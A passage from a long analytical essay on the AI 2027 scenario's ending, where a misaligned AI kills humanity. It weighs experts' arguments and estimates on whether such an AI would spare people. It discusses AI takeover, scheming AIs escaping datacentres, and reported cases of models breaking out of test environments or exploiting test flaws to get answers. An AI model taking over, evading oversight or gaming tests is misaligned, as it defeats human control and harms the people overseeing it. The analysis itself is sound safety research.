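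The AI's view of survival could matter more than the philosophers'. An AI that cared a little about people and regarded a scan as the person might kill everyone and still consider them safe. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that decides it can't spare much matter for humans, so it digitises their brains and leaves them alone in a simulated environment. The first people to work out how to control the environment then rule it until the stars die out. Such an AI would use resources to keep humans, which Consensus-1 hardly does, but every human body would still be dead.

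## How sure the authors are

Kokotajlo and colleagues hedge many of the smaller guesses in AI 2027. They write that they could be wrong about whether a misaligned AI would try to escape from its datacentres, that Agent-4's scheming could easily have gone unnoticed, and that they are very uncertain how quickly superintelligences could convert existing factories to make robots. The paragraph in which Consensus-1 kills everyone has one footnote, on whether people with stored brain scans have really died, but no caveat about whether the AI would kill them.

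The authors come closest to stating how sure they are in a box just before the story splits in October 2027. They explain that from this point on they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They say they are "not particularly attached" to this version of events. They explored many other branches while writing it, and they invite readers to write their own from wherever the story first seems to go wrong.

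The box comes before both endings, so its hedge applies as much to the ending in which humans stay in control as to the one in which they go extinct. The chess comparison is about methods. Someone who can't guess a grandmaster's next move can still be confident that the grandmaster will beat a beginner, because everyone knows the grandmaster is trying to win. In the same way, we might be confident that Consensus-1 would get what it wanted, even if we didn't know how. Whether it would then kill people depends on what it wants, which the comparison doesn't address.

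The authors were specific anyway because they thought it would be much less valuable to say only that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win. Working out the details, partly through tabletop exercises, gave them a better sense of the strategic situation. Kokotajlo described these exercises in a September 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. About ten people take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership and the AIs, and the person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned. A game like this can reveal flaws in a plan for taking power. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do with people afterwards, because a human player chooses the AI's goals.

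The same uncertainty once led Kokotajlo to cut the ending of his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the podcaster Patel interviewed him and Alexander on the day AI 2027 came out. Kokotajlo said he had meant the earlier forecast to continue through superintelligence. But when the scenario reached 2027, AI research was starting to automate itself, and he found the situation so confusing that he deleted the last chapter. Alexander said that the median outcome for a forecast like AI 2027 is total humiliation when everything goes differently, and that nobody who reads it will expect it to be an exception.

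Still, the killing is more than an illustration. The authors wrote the race ending without a particular outcome in mind, whereas for the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, they assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly produce it. So when they asked what an AI in Consensus-1's position would do next, killing everyone was the answer they found most plausible. They need not have thought it probable. If an AI could treat a defeated humanity in five or six different ways, the most likely might have a probability of only 30%. Lifland's estimate that a misaligned AI would kill everyone less than half the time is consistent with this.

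### Retelling the story

Kokotajlo made his bluntest statement about the killing in May 2025, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat asked him what happens once humans are superfluous to the AIs' plans. "And then they kill all the people, all the humans," Kokotajlo said. Douthat compared this to exterminating a colony of bunnies that made it a little harder than necessary to grow carrots. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that anyone who wanted to see what it looked like could read AI 2027.

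Kokotajlo was retelling the plot when he gave this answer. He and the interviewer were going through the branch in which the company chooses an easy fix for its suspect AI, a branch he had just called the doom scenario. Near the start of the interview, he had also said that AI 2027 was one scenario, a best guess with a lot of uncertainty, although his examples were about how fast things would go. His answer therefore shows that he reads the ending literally, as the death of every human, but it is little evidence of how likely he thinks that is.

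In the joke, the bunnies are only mildly in the way, which is closer to Greenblatt's version of the argument than to the scenario's. But Kokotajlo was agreeing with someone else's joke, so the difference may not reflect a considered position.

Four months later he was less definite. While telling 80,000 Hours how the wealth from superintelligence might reach everyone, he said that with misaligned AIs in charge "maybe no humans will get anything". Getting nothing could mean starving or being killed, but his "maybe" is about how the AIs would treat people after taking power, so it allows for AIs that give people something.

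In both interviews Kokotajlo also discussed what happens when human rulers no longer need other humans. Dictators have had some reason to treat people tolerably, because they need them to run factories and fill armies. A ruler with superintelligences and robots would lose that reason. Speaking to Douthat, he called this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse in some oil-rich countries. He fears that most people would lose their political power and perhaps their share of the wealth, but he doesn't predict that such a ruler would kill everyone.

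By his own reasoning, being useless isn't enough to get people killed, so the AI must differ from the dictator in some other way. The obvious candidate is that even a selfish human ruler usually cares whether the rest of humanity exists, and the AI might not.

Whether the AI would kill everyone depends on its goals, and Kokotajlo is as unsure of those as Lifland is. He told Patel that the team had several hypotheses about them and "picked one for purposes of telling the story". Patel compared the scenario to a hash function, in which a tiny change to the input gives a completely different output, and both guests agreed. If the story is that sensitive, its ending can't be much more certain than the AI's goals, unless AIs with the other candidate goals would also kill everyone.

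### An argument from history

Alexander came closer to giving an independent reason to expect the AI to kill people. Patel had asked why a million copies of an AI would unite against humanity, when theories that one class of people will unite against another have usually failed. Alexander replied that all of us descend from groups that exterminated other groups. He thinks one group turns on another mainly when it has an overwhelming advantage and when it is obvious who belongs to which side. The sides are often obvious when people divide by race, but often not when they divide by class, since a middle-class person could side with either the workers or the aristocrats. AIs and humans would meet both conditions.

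Kokotajlo added that the winners needn't be united. Cortés had to break off his conquest of Mexico to fight a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fell into civil war during the conquest of Peru, but the Spanish still won in both places. Kokotajlo concluded that humans could fare badly even if AIs split into factions.

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are better evidence for takeover than for extinction. Enormous numbers of people died, largely from disease, but the Spanish wanted workers and tribute and did not set out to kill everyone. Most people in both countries today have indigenous ancestors. Consensus-1 wouldn't need human workers, so the comparison may make extinction look less likely than it is. A large advantage and a clear boundary between the groups make extermination easier, but the stronger side still needs a reason to do it. In this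 exchange, Alexander was explaining how AIs could come to act together, not what they would gain by killing people.

### What the 70% covers

Kokotajlo is well known for his "p(doom)" of 70%. The term is slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI, and people disagree about what counts. When he gave the figure to Patel in April 2025, he said that many things have to go right. If the United States slows down alone, China takes the lead, which he also considers a terrible future. If everyone races at full speed, humans lose control of the AIs. Even if researchers align the AIs in time, the powerful people involved still have to agree to share power, or the result is a dictatorship or an oligarchy. The failures he described therefore include a future in which obedient AIs help a few people rule everyone else, though nearly everyone might survive it.

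The number reached a much larger audience in July 2026 through The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a podcast interview. The episode's title gives a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but its description gives a 70% chance that AI leads to human extinction. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, disputes the description. Using a public transcript, he reports that the 70% refers to a very large catastrophe in which AIs take control, and that Kokotajlo corrects himself during the interview to say that extinction is only one form the catastrophe could take.

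Hamamoto is probably right. His account isn't ideal evidence, because he writes for a company that sells AI services and had an AI help with the article. But a podcast's description is written to attract listeners, and his version fits what Kokotajlo has said elsewhere. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo for the probability of ending up in one of the good sets of worlds, and he said 25% or 30%. That leaves 70% or 75% for all the bad ones together. For his chance of extinction to be 70%, everybody would have to die in nearly every bad future, which would leave almost no room for the dictatorships that worry him so much.

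The meaning of Kokotajlo's figure seems to shift a little. His explanation to Patel included oligarchies run by humans, whereas Hamamoto describes a catastrophe in which the AIs are in control. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours not to take his estimate very seriously, because he has no detailed model with a probability for each possible future.

Anyone who quotes 70% as the chance that everyone dies is assuming that an AI takeover always ends in extinction. If the whole 70% is AI takeover and, as Lifland estimates, less than half of takeovers end in extinction, the chance of extinction is below 35%. That figure is rough because it combines two people's opinions, and Kokotajlo may well think extinction after a takeover is more likely than Lifland does.

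Alexander told Patel that his p(doom) was about 20%, the lowest on the team. His figure leaves out oligarchy, and he described the other 80% as scenarios "where we survive", including many that he would be unhappy about. His 20% is therefore much closer to a probability of extinction than Kokotajlo's 70% is, and the two figures differ partly because they count different outcomes.

Alexander's reasons for being more hopeful all concern avoiding a takeover. He thinks ordinary training might produce something like an aligned AI. He also thinks AIs might solve the alignment problem while humans still have some control over them, since even a misaligned AI would have reason to work out how to give its successor the goals it intends. Much would then depend on how carefully the companies check the AIs' answers. He didn't mention the possibility that AIs might take over and leave people alive. He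 may have thought it too unlikely to matter, or he may have been treating takeover and death as one event, as people often do when they give a p(doom).

### The later plans

The AI Futures Project released its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Unlike AI 2027, it is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and let each other check compliance. Kokotajlo discussed it later that month in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* and outlined the group's short scenarios for three worse paths.

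In Plan D, which stands for "default" or "do nothing", the companies race as fast as they can and put AIs in charge of research, while the government puts them in charge of parts of the military. Plan C is the same race with modest safeguards, which can't slow America by more than a few months or China would catch up. Plan B adds attempts to degrade China's AI, perhaps by sabotage. Negotiations fail in all three because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

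Plan D closely resembles the politics of the race ending. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo thinks the world is heading for something more like Plan D than Plan A. The group gives Plan A, or something similar, a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo said that, all things considered, researchers won't solve the alignment problem in time. He thinks it is more likely than not, under current conditions, that "our AIs will turn on us".

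He makes that forecast in his own voice, unlike his answer to Douthat, but he predicts betrayal without saying how many people would die. "Loss of control", which he ranks as the worst of five dangers from superintelligence, is just as broad. In the interview, the term even covers a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo expects future AIs with longer-term goals to fail in far more ambitious ways, and killing everyone would be the extreme case.

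Even if governments adopted Plan A, he would put the chance of what 80,000 Hours calls "total catastrophe" at roughly 15%, close to the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette, the comparison used in the interview. This figure too may include futures in which most people survive, because Plan A is meant to prevent extreme concentrations of power as well as AI takeover. Still, "total catastrophe" sounds more like extinction than "going horribly wrong" does.

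## What it would cost to leave humans alive

Consensus-1 kills people because they get in the way of its building, so the strength of its motive depends on how much it would lose by leaving them alive. In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. For scale, a billionth of the world's annual economic output is roughly $100,000, and a trillionth is roughly $100.

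Christiano thought the main loss to the AI would be time. An AI that expanded at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. He thought the energy stored in living things, which Soares had given as a reason for killing, was negligible by comparison. Greenblatt's estimate is similar. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything AIs could eventually use.

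### What a month is worth

Neither of them explains how a month's delay becomes a share of resources. Delay loses resources because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so every year some galaxies move beyond the reach of even light sent from here. The philosopher Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a civilisation setting out today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a sphere that holds about 20 billion galaxies. Each year of delay shrinks the sphere's radius by about one light year and puts about three galaxies, or about one in five billion, permanently out of reach. Slower ships would reach fewer galaxies, but a year's delay would lose about the same share of them.

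A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. An AI willing to give up a billionth of the reachable universe could accept five years of delay, and one willing to give up a trillionth could accept a little under two days. Christiano's range covers everything in between, and a month is well within it.

These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology. Ord warns that the limits may not hold if the expansion of the universe does not keep accelerating. In that case galaxies might never pass out of reach, and delay would lose even less. Delay also wastes starlight, because stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light. But the Sun has about five billion years left and smaller stars have far longer, so missing a month of light also loses one part in tens of billions.

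A commenter under Greenblatt's notes objected that even a small share is still a lot of galaxies. A quarter of a galaxy contains tens of billions of stars. Another commenter assumed that keeping one person in minimal comfort takes 100 times their body weight in matter, and estimated that an ideal computer using that matter could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers would in three billion years. On the same assumption, eight billion people would need about 64 billion tons of matter, or one five-billionth of Mercury's mass. The resources needed are enormous in absolute terms but a tiny share of the total, and which of these matters to an AI depends on how it cares about people, if it does.

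### Uploads, shelters or the whole Earth

Greenblatt compares three ways of keeping people alive. Preserving the Earth from catastrophic environmental damage would take the largest share of the AI's resources, though he still expects that share to be less than a billionth. Keeping people in shelters while industry boils the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that was barely willing to give up resources for human survival might therefore leave people living indoors on a dead planet, or as software. An AI that also cared about wild animals would need to preserve the Earth.

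In the comments, Greenblatt explains how building shelters could delay the AI so little. The AI would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them quickly. It would then build them and move everyone in, pausing if needed so that pollution didn't kill people first, before resuming its expansion. Sparing the Earth would mean doing more of the growth in space, which he thinks would take less than three extra years and probably less than one. Upkeep hardly matters by comparison, since even giving humans their own star would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of the available resources. That fits Ord's estimate that 10²¹ to 10²³ stars are within reach.

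In mid-2030 Consensus-1 has perhaps one robot for every 150 people, so it could not house everyone in a month with robots alone. If it kept building around people until 2034, its industry would double about six more times, giving it roughly one robot for every two or three people. Heat would probably not have made the Earth unlivable by then, although chemical pollution might have. People could also do much of the work themselves, since most displaced workers have nothing to do by 2030. In AI 2027, displaced workers build factories in 2028 while Agent-5 instructs them in every detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

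Uploading people may not save the AI much compared with sheltering them. Greenblatt points out that the main drawback of uploading is the delay while the AI rounds people up and scans them, which he thinks is comparable to the delay for shelters. Consensus-1 scans its victims after killing them, so it doesn't have to round anyone up, but its robots still have to reach and scan billions of bodies. If this takes nearly as long as moving people into shelters would have, killing them saves very little time. Once it has the scans, it has already done most of the work of keeping people as uploads. Running the uploads would take almost no resources, so Greenblatt would expect an AI to run them if it had any motive to do so.

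### The price of the land

Consensus-1 would lose little growth by leaving people some land, according to a rough calculation that comes from none of these writers. At 40,000 people per square kilometre, about the density of the city of Manila, eight billion people need 200,000 square kilometres, or about 0.13% of the Earth's land. If industry is limited by land and every square kilometre is equally useful, leaving that land to people makes industry 0.13% smaller. If industry doubles every year, this puts it about 17 hours behind where it would have been, and it stays that far behind from then on, including when it expands into space. At Manhattan's lower density, the delay would be about a day.

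People also need food. If the AI left them today's cropland as well, about 11% of the land, industry would have to grow by about 12% to catch up, which would take two months. Indoor farming would need much less space but would take effort to build.

A faster-growing economy loses less time, because it makes up the same shortfall sooner. If industry doubled every eight months, the delay would be about 11 hours if the AI left people their cities, and six weeks if it also left them the cropland. The calculation also ignores the sea, where Consensus-1 has already built, so it overstates people's share of the possible sites. But growth might be slower at first in space. If industry there doubled only every five years, the delays would be three and a half days and ten months.

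Pollution from the rest of the planet could kill people living on reserved land, so the land figures leave out part of what the AI would give up to keep humans alive. The following table converts each delay into a share of the reachable universe at Ord's rate.

| What the AI does | Delay | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves land for dense cities | 17 hours | 0.4 trillionths |
| Moves everyone into shelters (Greenblatt) | probably under a month | under 17 trillionths |
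| Leaves today's cropland too | two months | 34 trillionths |
| Spares the Earth (Greenblatt) | probably under a year | under 200 trillionths |
| Starts "a few years" late, taken as three (AI 2027) | three years | 600 trillionths |

### A tiny sliver

The last row comes from the footnote on Agent-5's patience, where Kokotajlo and colleagues call the loss "a tiny sliver of the lightcone". The lightcone is the part of the universe that Agent-5 could ever reach. Agent-5 would rather accept that delay, which is many times longer than the one shelters would require, than take risks.

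The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) had made the same comparison for human civilisation. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades. He calculated that lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom's reasoning makes speed a very weak motive for the killing. To save a month, a patient AI would accept at most an extra one-in-60-billion chance of losing everything. The attack would not be worth the month saved if it had even a one-in-a-billion chance of going disastrously wrong, for instance because someone had hidden a rival AI that took advantage of the chaos. Leaving people alive also carries risks, which could be larger, but avoiding those risks would be a different motive from the one in the story, where Consensus-1 kills people because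 they are an impediment.

The amounts of material involved also support the footnote about sparing the Earth and mining Mercury and the asteroids instead. A single asteroid about 20 kilometres across contains roughly ten trillion tons, so Consensus-1 could have built its first rings of satellites without taking anything from the Earth except the equipment needed to start.

These footnotes make it hard to see how people could be "too much" of an impediment, since Consensus-1 was willing to accept much longer delays for other reasons. But they don't show that an indifferent AI would spare anyone, since even 17 hours is a gain. AI 2027 also says the Earth would be preserved only if it mattered to Agent-4, which implies that Consensus-1 could easily spare it but would need a reason. The footnotes do make the ending fragile. If killing people gains Consensus-1 only a few trillionths of its resources,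 then a use for living people worth slightly more would be enough to save them, or a similarly small amount of kindness.

### Sunlight and the billionaire

Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence would not spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* reprints the argument, which he first posted on Twitter in 2024. He was responding to "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. Many of them claimed that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources.

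Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share of the Sun's output to let sunlight reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't send a stranger $77 unless he wanted to.

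Some readers replied that Arnault does give money away. He has donated around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the example, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others answered that he picks the causes himself, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that he doesn't help people just because it would cost him little. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random until he was broke, he would make fewer than three billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he could spend $77 on.

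Critics also complained that Yudkowsky had picked a weak opponent and ignored Christiano, who had argued that an AI might care about people a little. In a clarification, Yudkowsky explains that he deliberately refuted only the argument that the Earth is safe because the solar system is large. He adds that if an AI did care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would keep every human body running.

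He is right on that narrow point, and Christiano and Greenblatt don't dispute it. They disagree with him about whether an AI would have a reason to accept even a tiny loss to leave humans alive.

Leaving Earth its sunlight would also take much less from the AI than the analogy suggests. An AI whose industry doubled every year would make up for the missing 4.5 parts in ten billion in about a fiftieth of a second, and in the long run it would have the output of at least 10²¹ other stars. Protecting people from its early industry would delay the AI, and it would lose far more from that delay than from the missing sunlight. But if Arnault's fortune stood for the reachable universe, a month's delay would cost him less than $3, and leaving land for everyone's cities would cost about seven cents.

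Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the AI wants all the sunlight it can get. An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to touch the Earth's share. In the second half of the posts that MIRI reprints, he says he doesn't expect an AI like that because companies train AIs to solve harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a computer that, because of a bug, had failed to start. Instead of giving up, o1 used a flaw in the test system to start the computer and make it output the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. Consensus-1 fits the assumption in any case, because one of the drives it inherits from Agent-4 is to gain resources.

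### When the price is not small

These figures all apply to a patient AI without serious competitors. If two equally matched AIs were racing and each doubled its industry every year, the one that paused for a month to build shelters would end about 6% smaller than its rival. That loss is billions of times what an AI with no rival would lose from a month's delay, and it could decide a war between them. Greenblatt lists such a race as an exception to his figures, but only if the AIs can't coordinate and protecting people would take a substantial fraction of an AI's resources.

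Consensus-1 has no rival and isn't at war with humans. Greenblatt says that by the time the AI kills people in AI 2027, their deaths hardly affect its chances of keeping power. He thinks mass killing at any earlier point would have made events less predictable and risked a stronger response, while the AI could gain power steadily by waiting.

Aliens could still increase the loss from delay. Suppose Consensus-1's expansion eventually stopped about fifty million light years away because it met civilisations spreading towards it equally fast. Each year of delay would move that border half a light year inwards, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 400 million of its territory, which is more than a billionth. AI 2027 implies that aliens are probably no closer than this, but gives no reason to think that they are this close.

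Greenblatt also allows that an AI might care slightly about people but never act on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing small, easy goals unrelated to their other work, because even a trivial task needs somebody to organise it. Consensus-1 seems unlikely to have this problem. It keeps the genomes of every plant and animal and breeds creatures to sit in offices and watch its work, so it evidently can pursue minor interests.

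The last possibility is that the AI is impatient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would lose it about 0.08% of what it cared about, some 50 million times what a patient AI would lose. It would also care very little about distant galaxies, which it could not reach for millions of years, and a great deal about the Earth's factories. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from a plan that takes years and has more reason to accept a deal that humans offer it now.

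The footnote about Agent-5 is better evidence that Consensus-1 is patient than the two and a half years that pass before the killing. Even an impatient AI might wait that long if attacking early was risky enough.

But that footnote covers only one of the AIs that Consensus-1 serves. Its Chinese counterpart might have been less patient. Both could then have gained from a compromise that gave the impatient one more of the Earth and the nearby planets, which it could use soonest, and the patient one more of the distant galaxies. The AI with the most say over the Earth would then have had the most to lose from sparing people. AI 2027 doesn't suggest that the two made such a bargain, but it describes the Chinese AI's goals too vaguely to rule one out.

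## Whether the AI would be slightly kind

A month's delay would lose Consensus-1 about 17 trillionths of the universe it could reach, so it would need to care only a little about people to let them live. Christiano thinks an AI could easily care that much, even if its developers had failed to give it the goals they intended. He argued this in a long exchange with Soares under Soares's 2023 post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*.

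He used "kindness" narrowly, to mean respecting the preferences of weak creatures that already exist. Being kind to cows in this sense means caring what the existing cows want, not just liking how cows look. He was interested only in slight kindness, which would not extend to making a real sacrifice for a weaker species.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano starts with humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans have many preferences, which vary between people and often conflict within one person. One of them is some concern for creatures that can neither help nor harm us. Christiano thought people would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on this concern, and actual spending supports this. Americans alone give around $20 billion a year to environmental and animal charities, roughly a five-thousandth of the world's output.

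He then argues that selection would have little effect on such a concern, because a creature that spends a millionth of its resources on others loses almost nothing. Whether a mind ends up slightly kind therefore depends mostly on accidents of how it formed, and a mind with more separate preferences has more chances of having a kind one. For example, if a mind had a thousand minor preferences, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be about 63%.

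AIs seem to have at least as many ways to become kind as our ancestors did. They learn by imitating people, who are somewhat kind. Their trainers reward them for seeming kind, and treating people well usually earns a high score. Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to weak creatures, which is a millionth of the human level. He saw no basis for such confidence.

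One objection is that every species would think its own quirks were natural and expect other minds to share them. Christiano accepted this for a taste like the love of art, since only a species that loves art would ask whether AIs will love it too. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it will be kind, even if the species itself was not. Humans are therefore a fair sample, though only a single case.

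In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky believes human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of favours and relatives, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice, and AIs practically none. Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If ten unrelated accidents each pushed people towards kindness, a mind with a different history would probably have had other accidents that did the same. He is right if each accident contributes on its own. Kindness would be very rare if it needed all ten together, but Yudkowsky's examples look more like separate contributions.

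Christiano found one opposing argument more convincing. Evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors weren't smart enough to work out when kindness would benefit them, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. That training could remove any kindness the AI no longer needs as a rule of thumb. Christiano replied that this would happen only if kindness lowered the AI's scores. He agreed that enough training on cases where kindness was a serious disadvantage would eventually remove it.

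### Care of the right kind

Soares's post is mainly about a different mistake, which is to expect every intelligent being to care about minds unlike its own. He himself would be happy with a future full of strange artificial minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand. In one of his parables, humans meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen, who would like to kill all the humans and take their resources. The humans ask whether sentient life naturally respects other sentient life, and the drones answer, "that's a you thing". Wanting aliens to flourish is itself a human value, so somebody has to get it into the AI. Christiano accepted that broad concern for others isn't automatic, but he thought an AI could easily have a trace of it.

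In the discussion, Soares conceded that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences "in precisely the right way", but he doubted that it would find that way. It might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful would survive what they wished for. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to give it what it wanted. On this view, giving an AI a trace of the right kind of care is nearly as hard as fully aligning it, because the difficulty lies in what the AI cares about rather than how much.

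Christiano answered that ordinary kindness leaves more room for error. People who try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate it will try something else. They can tell that the creatures don't want to die without a theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. Another participant added that anyone worried about harming the creatures could leave them alone.

Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether the AI would kill people. Working out what a good life for a baby would be takes some philosophy, but a superintelligence would almost certainly know that most people want to live. In most of Soares's examples, people end up altered or ruined rather than dead. Soares himself said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to expect a misaligned AI to keep existing humans and warp them to its taste. Humans would survive in that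 case, though many people might prefer death.

A commenter under Greenblatt's notes argued that if AIs had a decent chance of respecting existing people's preferences, the alignment problem would be about 90% solved, because developers would only need to amplify what was already there. Greenblatt thinks a small preference of this kind is reasonably likely even if companies do no more about alignment than business requires. The two views are compatible if amplifying the preference is hard, which it might be. Training can strengthen a motive only when the motive changes something that the trainers can score, and a concern on which an AI would spend only a billionth of its resources would hardly ever change anything.

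Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought an AI might start with something like human kindness and then lose it by thinking harder. It might come to see ideas such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" as confused, just as many people now see the idea of gods who live in the sky. Someone who stops making offerings to those gods doesn't feel they have become cruel. Habryka suspected that after enough reflection he himself would give no special weight to the beings who happen to be alive today. Christiano doubted that reflection would make humans in general lose nearly all their kindness.

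Someone else in the thread argued that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own reflection away from conclusions that horrified it. This is a good answer to the fear that its values would change suddenly, but it works less well if they change through a long series of small revisions that each look harmless to the AI.

### Peaches and apples

Even if the AI cares slightly, people might get nothing. Another commenter under Greenblatt's notes imagined someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. If both fruits cost the same, this person buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cares about people a billionth as much as it cares about research may spend nothing on them, rather than a billionth of its resources.

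A small calculation shows when it would. Let the AI give people a share *x* of its resources and put the rest into research, and let *a* be the weight it places on people, here a billionth. If value grows in proportion to resources, the total is

*a*·*x* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *x*).

Moving resources from research to people then gains about a billionth of what it loses, so the best choice of *x* is zero. Now suppose that returns diminish, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, the total is

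*a*·ln *x* + (1 − *a*)·ln(1 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* equals *a*. The first few resources that go to people are worth so much that the AI gives them the full billionth, about 60 times what it would lose by waiting a month. An AI might also treat people's survival as a side constraint, meaning a limit on how it pursues everything else. If it refused to kill people whenever sparing them took less than a billionth, it would give up the 17 trillionths and put all the rest into research.

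The fruit comparison leaves out the price. If an apple cost a thousandth as much as a peach, the same shopper would get better value from the apple. Similarly, an AI whose values grow in proportion to resources would still spare people if it valued their survival more than anything else it could do with the same resources. Those resources, a quarter of a galaxy, amount to about three stars for every person alive, so the AI would have to care about people a great deal to prefer one living human to three solar systems full of laboratories.

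Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring he means a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however large they are. He agrees that an AI might prefer a world with people in it and still prefer an extra galaxy to the people, but he calls that a slight preference and doesn't expect it to save anyone. He and the commenter disagree about whether an AI that cared about people would set aside a fixed share of its resources for them or only a fixed amount, which would be negligible beside billions of galaxies.

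The commenter thought that caring by shares describes people and parliaments reasonably well, but fits poorly with AIs that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Someone else called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale, arguing that the habit would badly damage its general abilities if it applied everywhere. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences might not be fully proportional to resources, or might concern more than how matter ends up arranged. The argument about abilities is weaker than it sounds, because the habit need not apply everywhere, just as an accountant can be exact about money and still refuse to sell a wedding ring at any price.

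Consensus-1's behaviour gives Greenblatt some support. If all its values grew in proportion to resources, it would find whatever gave the most value per ton and build only that, plus the equipment needed to make it. But it also built offices full of approving creatures, which seem to be a small drive getting a small share of the resources. If kindness had been among Agent-4's small drives, it would probably have got a share too. This is weak evidence, though, because AI 2027 was describing a strange world, not working out the optimal use of resources.

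### Other small preferences

An AI that could have a tiny wish to keep people alive could also have tiny wishes to do other things with them. A reader asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in arbitrary power over others. Christiano thought AIs were much less likely than humans to be spiteful, because he couldn't see how spite would help an AI in training. The reader suggested that spite could arise if developers trained AIs to compete with each other, or tried to teach them a sense of justice and got it slightly wrong.

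Our treatment of animals shows how easily other interests can outweigh kindness. People give billions of dollars to animal charities and also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. But they gain a lot from killing them, or think they do. Christiano claimed only that we wouldn't kill cows for an arbitrarily insignificant reason, and sparing people would take so little from Consensus-1 that its reason for killing them would be close to insignificant.

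Even without malice, an AI's other concerns could use up the resources it might have spent on people. One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that an AI might care about an almost endless list of things as much as it cares about people. If it had a trillion such concerns and divided its resources equally among them, people would get a trillionth, enough for less than two days' delay. Another reader noted that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as humans would need more resources to act on that concern, since shelters for people would no longer be enough.

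The following estimates of AI kindness are all intuitive guesses. In one comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to want to keep humans alive at roughly 50%. In another, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to devote more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keeping humans alive, and said he had become a bit less optimistic after thinking about it more. A ten-billionth would cover about six months of delay, which is plenty for shelters but might not be enough to spare the Earth. The reader with the endless list thought survival through niceness was no more than about 25% likely, and personally put it much lower.

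### What current models prefer

Language models offer some evidence about minds that learned from human writing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of values that would predict the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled.

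Mazeika and colleagues compared how AI models value human lives by varying how many people from each country an outcome would save and fitting logarithmic curves to the results. The curves implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

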